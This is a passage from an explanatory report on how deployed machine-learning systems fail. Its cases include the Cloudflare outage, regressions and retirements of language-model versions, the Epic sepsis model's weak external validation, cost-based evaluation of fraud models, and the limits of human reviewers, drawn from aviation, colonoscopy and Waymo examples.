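Finding the cause took longer because the permission change was reaching the database gradually. Every five minutes the query ran on either an updated or an unchanged part of the database, so the network sometimes received a bad file and sometimes a good one. The network kept failing and recovering, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also happened to go down. The gradual rollout might have given an early warning if someone had been checking the feature file for changes.

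| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two affected services bypass the new proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation of new feature files |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

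The account's text gives 11:20 as the time of the first failures, but its timeline gives a later time. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded failures from about 11:30.

The failure spread beyond bot detection. Cloudflare's page delivery and security services returned errors, as did Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare products rely on. Most users could not log in through Access, which controls entry to companies' internal applications. Turnstile, a tool for telling people from bots, stopped loading. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, so most customers could not get in to change their settings. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30.

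Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off across the network, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors. Removing the duplicates would have prevented this outage. Keeping the last good file whenever a new one fails is probably the more valuable protection, because it also works against faults nobody has thought of.

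### When a better model makes the system worse

Contracts and validation are designed to catch bad data, so an update that makes a model more accurate can pass all these checks and still harm the systems that depend on it.

Suppose a model judges 10,000 cases, and an update raises its accuracy from 90% to 92%. Of the 9,000 cases that it previously got right, 3% become wrong:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
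|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,730 | 270 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The staff who use the model have learned where the old version goes wrong, and they catch 80% of those errors. Before the update, 200 errors get past them. If they catch none of the new kind, the number afterwards is

0.2 × 530 + 270 = 376

The updated model makes 200 fewer errors, but the number that reach customers nearly doubles. If staff catch a fraction c of the familiar errors and none of the 270 new ones, the update does harm whenever 530(1 − c) + 270 is greater than 1,000(1 − c), which happens when c is above about 43%. If nobody checks the output, the update is a clear improvement. The harm may fade as staff learn the new pattern.

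*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect with paid online workers, who sorted objects as defective or sound with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead get a perfect answer by giving up the reward for that round. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and workers had to discover the kind of object on which it predictably failed, such as blue squares.

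After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, it kept failing on the same kind of object. For another, it failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before (small blue squares, for example), which made the update backward compatible. For a third, the update was incompatible because Marvin also failed on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the teams' results, but teams with the incompatible one did worse than if Marvin had never changed, because the workers had to learn its weaknesses again.

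The payments explain part of this result. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. That worker would gain 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 rounds, less than the penalty for accepting one wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues chose the penalty to imitate high-stakes work, so an incompatible update would probably do less damage where mistakes are less serious.

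They also found that ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model performed better in all six comparisons, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first model's correct answers. As a remedy they added a penalty for new errors to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

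new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right)

A larger λ makes the model keep more of the old correct answers. Compatibility improved at first with little loss of performance, but further improvements reduced performance more.

Other programs can adapt to a model's mistakes much as people do. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) suggests two measures for judging an update. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that remain correct. In the example above, this is 8,730 out of 9,000, or 97%. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's errors that the old one also made, here 530 out of 800, or about 66%. The second measure is useful when a model is so accurate that the first is high almost automatically.

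Even retraining on the same data can cause new errors. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical examples, changing only the random choices made during training. Both models in a pair averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second got wrong about 5.5% of the examples the first got right. A team that retrains every week therefore has to test each retrained model.

Srivastava and colleagues also simulated a company that reads receipts with a text-recognition model and compares the names with a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle" with zeros. Updating the model with more training data raised its accuracy on single characters from 64% to 77%. However, some of the new data had mislabelled characters, and accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. The estimated chance of misreading "G00gle" rose from 85% to 99%, and for "Nlke" it rose from 55% to 86%. The researchers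 chose to mislabel easily confused characters, so we can infer little about ordinary updates from the size of the effect. Still, a rise in average accuracy can hide a fall in accuracy on the few characters that a fraud check needs.

Retraining the dependent system can repair a correction cascade. But in *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that an update can do harm even after retraining, which they call a self-defeating improvement. Their system used two cameras. One model estimated disparity, the difference in an object's position between the two images, which determines the object's distance. Separate detectors used those estimates to find cars and pedestrians.

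A new disparity model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, one type of detector scored lower on a scale where 100 is perfect, falling from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians. The score of a second type of pedestrian detector hardly changed.

The causes differed for cars and pedestrians. The new disparity model was better for nearby objects but worse for distant ones, and most of the cars were far away. The pedestrian test included only people within 20 metres, where the disparity estimates had improved, but the detector had also trained on distant people, whose outlines were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby people, it scored 34.2 with the new disparity model and 30.5 with the old one. Engineers therefore need to know which errors matter to each dependent system before deciding whether to change the upstream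 model or the downstream training.

Wu and colleagues suggest limiting how much a model's outputs can vary between versions, for example by calibrating them, but they did not test this. Calibration would keep a score of 0.8 meaning the same thing on average, but individual cases could still change from right to wrong.

### When a language model changes

Many companies rent language models from providers, who decide when to replace the models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and repeated each question 50 times because answers vary between attempts. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was unlikely to explain the drop.

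All nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the average mathematics score rose by 7.3 points, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' answers varied, so there might be fewer changes in a typical application. Their results are still a strong reason for companies to test models repeatedly on their own tasks, since random variation in a single attempt can easily look like a change.

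Some of the losses were almost entirely due to format. On the instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when small differences in layout were ignored. A person might not notice those differences, but a program that requires an exact format could reject the answer.

The same problem affects agents, which have to give their tools instructions in a form the tools accept. Tursio, a company whose software turns questions in ordinary English into database queries, ran into it when it changed models. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that all of Tursio's tests passed with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% passed with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented database column names, and GPT-4.5-preview also produced output that Tursio's programs could not read. More explicit instructions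 raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%. The tests favoured the old model because Tursio had developed them while using it, but its customers depended on the same behaviour.

For an agent, the data contract should include each tool's name, its permitted inputs and the format of its output. The program that runs the tool can then check each instruction against the contract before carrying it out. This check would stop a query for a missing column, but catching a valid query that answers the wrong question still requires tests with known answers.

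If a system could detect the cases that an update has made worse, it could send them back to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict such cases in small open models. The new model's confidence was the best signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the two versions disagreed helped more often with harder mathematics and code. Many of the signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial providers usually don't offer, and the method needs the old model to remain available.

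### When a provider retires a model

A provider can also withdraw a model permanently. Unlike a temporary outage, a withdrawal has a set date that users can plan for, but many don't. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, and the median replacement in the whole sample came 39 days after it.

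This doesn't mean that 82% of the applications broke. In a sample checked by two people, only 40% of the late replacements were repairs to a working service. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no breakage mentioned, and most of the rest were tidying. Some applications were probably not in use at the time.

Longer notice seems to help. Users of Anthropic's models had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of the replacements were late. Users of OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building assistants, had a year, and only 13% were late. But replacing that service required more rewriting, which may also have encouraged planning. For several OpenAI models with about six months' notice, 59% to 97% of replacements were still late, so notice is not the only factor.

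Two common reasons for confidence turned out to be weak. Applications with a layer of code that made it easier to switch models were about as likely to be late as the others. Projects that had already been through one retirement were no more likely to act before the next, although they reacted sooner after the shutdown.

Most retired models produced an obvious error, but about 8% of the genuine replacements involved silent failure. One application that identified dog breeds handled the error by returning "Golden Retriever" for every picture. Changing the model's name did not always restore service, because some replacement models rejected settings that the old ones had accepted. The median replacement added 6 lines of code in simple applications, 63 in those using agents or tools, and 693 where developers had trained a customised version of the retired model.

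In 94% of the replacements, developers had to edit the program itself because it contained the model's name. Keeping the name in a settings file would reduce many of these changes to a single line. Kim also recommends an automatic check that looks up the retirement date of each model named in a company's code and fails before the provider shuts that model down. The check needs to fail early enough for the team to run its own tests on the old model and its replacement, because the team can't compare their answers after the shutdown.

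## Checking that the model suits the task

Two systems can use the same format, units and timing for every score and still produce bad decisions because the model doesn't suit the task. This fault is hard to find because the model and the tests it passes before release are often based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

### Where the model and the task disagree

The training target, the quantity that a model learns to predict, may be a poor stand-in for the real goal. The shop wants to stop fraud, but it has no complete record of fraudulent orders, so it might train its model on chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses after a customer disputes them. Some victims never notice a fraudulent payment, and some honest customers dispute a purchase they have forgotten. A model could predict chargebacks perfectly and still miss every fraud that nobody reported.

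Distribution shift can take several forms. The inputs change if the shop starts selling in another country. The relationship between the inputs and fraud changes if criminals switch from single large orders to many small ones. Fraud can also become more or less common, which changes how often the model's flags are right. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 daily orders are fraudulent, and the model flags 700 of them along with 1,300 honest ones, so 35% of its flags are right. If fraud then halves, and the model still catches 70% of it and flags the same share of honest orders, only about 21% of its flags are right.

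The shift can also exist from the first day of use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous. In a clinic, the model would help make that judgement, so the marks wouldn't be there yet.

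Some methods can't supply what the task needs. To weigh the likely loss from an order against the cost of reviewing it, the shop needs calibrated probabilities, which a model that only ranks orders by risk doesn't provide. If customers can appeal refund decisions, the shop needs repeatable answers, which a language model doesn't provide if its answers vary between attempts.

Other tasks need a stated range of validity, meaning the conditions under which the system works. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a crash between a driverless shuttle and a truck. The truck driver was slowly backing up and expected the vehicle behind to do the same, but the shuttle had no rule for this and couldn't drive in reverse. Cummings argued that learned models do best where uncertainty is low, as in keeping a car between clear lane markings,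 and worst where a task calls for judgement, as with conflicting road signs. Newer systems can handle some problems that require planning or judgement, so her argument is now probably more useful for deciding where to test hardest than for ruling tasks out.

Finally, training may weight errors wrongly. A method that maximises accuracy gives a missed fraud the same weight as an unnecessary review, although the missed fraud may cost the shop fifty times as much.

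### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even with a suitable target and representative data, a training process may be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues use this term for a process that could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Which of these models the team gets is more or less arbitrary, and they may behave very differently in use.

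A simple model of an epidemic shows how this happens. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 0.5 and D is 5, the growth rate is 0.3 a day. If β is 0.4 and D is 10, it is also 0.3. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the first about 23% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 40%. More data from the same early weeks won't help much, whereas a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

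D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in much larger models. They trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

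The size of the effect depends on the type of stress. The pixelation was the most severe in the benchmark, but equally severe changes in brightness produced a spread of only 0.3 points. A larger model trained on far more images had much higher accuracy on pixelated images, at 55.5%, but that accuracy still varied several times as much as its accuracy on ordinary images.

Another of their experiments used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury. Doctors diagnose this condition from blood tests, and hospitals take extra tests at unusual hours when a patient needs close monitoring. A model can use test times as a clue, even though they depend partly on staffing and ward routines. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Models that had performed almost equally well then did worse, and their performance varied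 more. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records.

This failure differs from the one with the ink marks. If the ink helps to predict the diagnosis in all the training data, training favours models that use it, so retraining with another seed won't help. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models may already behave well, and the team needs an extra test or constraint to find them. In the kidney experiment, a model trained without the times did just as well on ordinary data.

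### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

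Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The numbers they report imply the following results for an alert at a score of 6 or more:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
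| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it correctly flagged, which further limited its possible benefit. Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis patients both triggered an alert and hadn't received timely antibiotics.

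The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers who evaluated its sepsis model had measured different things. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients. A model trained on this target learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, but the hospital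 needs help with the cases they haven't recognised.

Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had set the alert threshold too low, which would produce more false alerts. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The threshold objection is weak, because a higher threshold would cut false alerts but make the model miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold. The Prisma study measured deaths, the outcome hospitals care about most, but an association in a small sample can't show that the model caused the improvement.

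*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a threshold of 6, which Epic also recommended, on 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments. The model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Timing can also make a model look better than it is. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Clinicians already suspected sepsis by then, and their orders for tests and treatments signaled this to the model, as the ink around the skin lesions did.

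Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the first version and got an AUC of 0.65. AUCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Michigan's result was therefore fairly typical, but results varied too much for a hospital to rely on the average.

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different method and allowing each hospital to tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It beat the first version at every site. To make the sites comparable, the researchers chose a threshold for each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

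| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The thresholds differ so much that copying another hospital's could be a serious mistake. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

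The bottom row reflects a limit of the model, which can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. If we count those patients as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the 69.9% that the study included). A hospital that takes a long time to process blood tests would benefit less from the same model.

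False alerts also remained common. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to check 21 to 35 scores above the threshold. The study didn't measure whether the model saved lives. Because the alerts were live, they may also have changed how clinicians ordered the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoids this last problem. It covers 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston while the second version ran without showing its scores to staff. These hospitals hadn't tuned the model. Its AUC was 0.86 when judged by one score per stay, but 0.62 when judged by its hourly predictions, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

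The first figure is inflated by the way researchers chose each patient's score. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alerts. For patients without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but these stays were usually short, leaving less time for a false alert. In practice, staff receive alerts without knowing which patients will develop sepsis or when. The AUC fell further, to 0.53, when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, because an early false alert could suppress a later correct one.

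The hour-by-hour result was worse than in the four health systems with tuned models, where the AUC for individual predictions was 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Tuning may explain part of the gap, but the studies also used different methods. Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Forecasting house prices

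A company can lose money on forecasts that are right on average, depending on how it uses them. In 2021, the American property website Zillow closed its business of buying and reselling homes, saying that home prices had been harder to forecast than it expected. People disagree about how much of the failure was due to the forecasts and how much to the decisions based on them.

An invented example shows why the two are hard to separate. A company bids on 100 houses, each worth €300,000, and offers whatever its model predicts. Half the predictions are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so the average error is zero. Sellers accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, so the company buys 40 houses at €315,000 and 10 at €285,000. It pays €309,000 on average, which is €9,000 more than each house is worth.

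A test of the model's average error would not reveal the problem. More accurate forecasts would reduce the loss, but so would making lower offers, buying fewer houses, or testing the model only on houses whose owners accepted. The company's accounts would show a single loss on resale, whichever of these measures it had neglected. To work out how much each failure contributed, an investigator would need the forecast for each house on the day of the offer, any adjustment managers made to it, and the eventual sale price.

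### How a more accurate model can cost more

Suppose the shop is choosing between two fraud models. Of its 100,000 daily orders, 1,000 are fraudulent. Each review costs €2, each missed fraud costs €100, and reviewers recognise every fraud they check. The daily cost is

2 × orders flagged + 100 × frauds missed

| | Frauds caught | Orders flagged | Accuracy | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 2,000 | 98.4% | €34,000 |
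| Model B | 400 | 500 | 99.3% | €61,000 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | €100,000 |

Model B makes fewer than half as many errors as model A but costs nearly twice as much. Flagging nothing is also more accurate than model A, because almost all orders are legitimate. Model A sends 1,500 more orders to review than model B and catches 300 more frauds, so the shop can be confident that model A is cheaper without knowing the exact costs, as long as a missed fraud costs more than five reviews.

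The costs also determine where to set the threshold. If p is the probability that an order is fraudulent, a review is worth its price when 100p is greater than 2, so the shop should review orders with p above 2%. If turning away an honest customer costs €30, refusing a payment makes sense only when 100p is greater than 30(1 − p), or p is above about 23%. One model can support both decisions with two thresholds, but only if its probabilities are calibrated. The review team's limit of 3,000 orders a day may force the shop to set the review threshold higher.

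### A procedure for choosing

1. **State the decision.** Write down who will act on the output, what they will do and how much time they need. For sepsis, the model has to help before clinicians start treatment, which rules out judging it on later scores. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from an American non-profit research organisation, recommends that developers also record their assumptions and the intended uses, so that anyone who reuses the model elsewhere knows its limits.

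2. **Price each error.** Use a range of costs and check whether the choice of model changes within it. Some costs fall on people outside the company, such as an honest customer who can't buy medicine. MITRE argues for judging a system by its effect on people ahead of measures such as accuracy, and listing who bears each error is a practical way to start.

3. **Test on later data and at other sites.** A random split of past records puts the same months and the same places in both training and test data. The shop could instead train on orders up to June and test on those from July to December, leaving out one country entirely until the test. Every input must be one that was available at the moment of prediction. The team should train the model with several seeds and stress-test each version, then run its preferred one silently on live data, as the Boston hospitals did. For a model that gives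 repeated alerts, the results should include false alerts per true alert.

4. **Compare it with a simple baseline.** This might be a fixed rule, last month's average or a small statistical model. Suppose a rule that flags large orders from new accounts catches 550 frauds with 2,000 flags a day. It costs €49,000, which beats model B, so the more accurate model isn't worth having at any price. Model A saves €15,000 a day over the rule, and the shop can set that against the cost of running it. The same comparison applies to language models. If a refund policy consists of exact rules, an ordinary program can apply them and will give the same answer every time. A language model may still be useful for working out from a customer's message which product is broken and when it arrived, and the program can then make the decision.

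5. **Set the conditions for withdrawal.** Agree on them before release, while nobody has a working product to defend. The shop might withdraw model A if it costs more than the fixed rule for two weeks running, or if fewer than 20% of the orders it flags turn out to be fraudulent. Someone has to measure these figures after release, and a named person needs the authority to switch the model off. The fixed rule should stay in working order so that the shop has something to switch to.

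## Checking what the people around the model can do

The costs given for the shop's two fraud models hold only if reviewers recognise every fraud they check. If they recognise only 70%, another 210 frauds a day get through and model A's daily cost rises from €34,000 to €55,000. An imperfect model is often acceptable only because a human reviews its output, so a builder needs to know how often the reviewer will catch a mistake, and under what conditions.

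### What automation leaves for people to do

The problem is older than machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft whose operators watched the automatic controls and took over if something went wrong. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate.

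Operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator adjusts a plant with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again, but still has to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine operation.

Attention fades much faster. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

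An operator also needs time to understand the current situation. People who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that knowledge.

Even an alert expert may be unable to check the computer's reasoning. Companies install automation because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The shop's reviewers can't recalculate a fraud score in their heads, so they can only judge whether it looks plausible.

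A reviewer's judgement depends on what the reviewer can see. If the review screen takes the order amount from the field that changed from euros to cents, a €45 order appears as €4,500, and even a careful reviewer may well make the same mistake as the model and treat the order as suspicious, because both rely on that field.

Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe how wrong information led the American warship *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. The ship's computer had reassigned the airliner's original tracking number to a distant fighter jet. When someone asked about the old number, the operator correctly reported that it belonged to a descending fighter, and the crew fired on the airliner.

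People who lack the time to check a model's advice may follow it blindly or learn to ignore it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine an air traffic controller who could react either way to an AI assistant whose recommended landing sequence takes too long to understand. This is a worked example without data, but it is easy to imagine reviewers at the shop reacting in the same ways. If 50 reviewers work eight hours a day and spend eight minutes on each order, they can check 3,000 orders a day. If 12,000 were flagged, they would have two minutes for each.

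### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when its airspeed indicators froze up. Without reliable speed data, the autopilot disengaged and gave the crew full control. According to Breaking Defense, a news site that covers the military, the pilots were surprised by the handover and confused by the alarms, and could not work out what had happened. One of them kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the sea. All 228 people on board died.

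The autopilot was conventional software and did what its designers intended. When the failure occurred, the crew lost both the autopilot and the protection that would have overridden a dangerous command in normal flight. They had experienced this mode only in simulators. A machine-learning system's fallback to human control therefore needs testing under the conditions the person will face when taking over, with the alarms sounding and the usual protections off.

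Keeping people in command doesn't help if they don't know what their commands do. Breaking Defense also describes how American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. After the first shootdown, the army put the launchers on standby so they couldn't fire automatically. Later, a false report of an incoming missile led an officer to order the launchers to "ready", meaning that the crew should prepare. The order reconnected the launchers to a computer that was still in automatic mode. The battery fired and killed an American pilot.

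### Does adding a person improve the decision?

Accidents show how a reviewer can fail but not how often reviewers help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, which puts different tasks on one scale.

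People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as the shop's reviewers do.

The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made things worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

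| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that this is because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

These experiments predate the current generation of models, which outperform people at more tasks, so the unfavourable case is probably more common now. The experiments also varied widely, and many took place in settings unlike a real workplace. The shop needs its reviewers partly for the day when the model breaks, not just for average accuracy, and a test on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how they would do then.

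*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same research, is more encouraging. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without ever learning the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants were told the right answers. People and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (g = 0.12), and worse when they didn't (g = −0.17).

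The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, g was 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that people need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one. But no study had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and the estimate for explanations with feedback has a wide range that includes zero. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test the idea.

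Fraud may take weeks to confirm, and by then the reviewer will have forgotten the order. But the shop could easily have new reviewers practise on past orders whose outcomes it already knows.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Bainbridge's warning about unused skill has some support from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who had used such a system became worse at finding adenomas without it.

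They compared ordinary colonoscopies, all done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results for 19 experienced doctors:

| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Those in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

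The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the fall was real and AI caused it, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

Other explanations are possible because the study didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have affected the results. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and the association remained, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Three months of data from one country also can't show whether the effect lasts.

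Other evidence is sparse and mixed. The review found no other study that measured this effect directly, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises interpreting the result with caution. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which describes a Norwegian trial, says little is known about whether doctors gain or lose skill over time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Both findings could be true if AI helps beginners learn what to look for but lets experts look less carefully.

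An individual doctor would probably not notice such a decline. The 19 doctors averaged 34 unassisted colonoscopies each in the later period. At the old rate, each would have found adenomas in about ten patients, but they found them in about eight. A hospital has to pool results from many doctors to see the change, and the shop has to do the same with its reviewers.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

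Even a skilled, attentive reviewer can have too many cases to handle. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

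According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that staff fell behind. Some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. The company had introduced these confirmations early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

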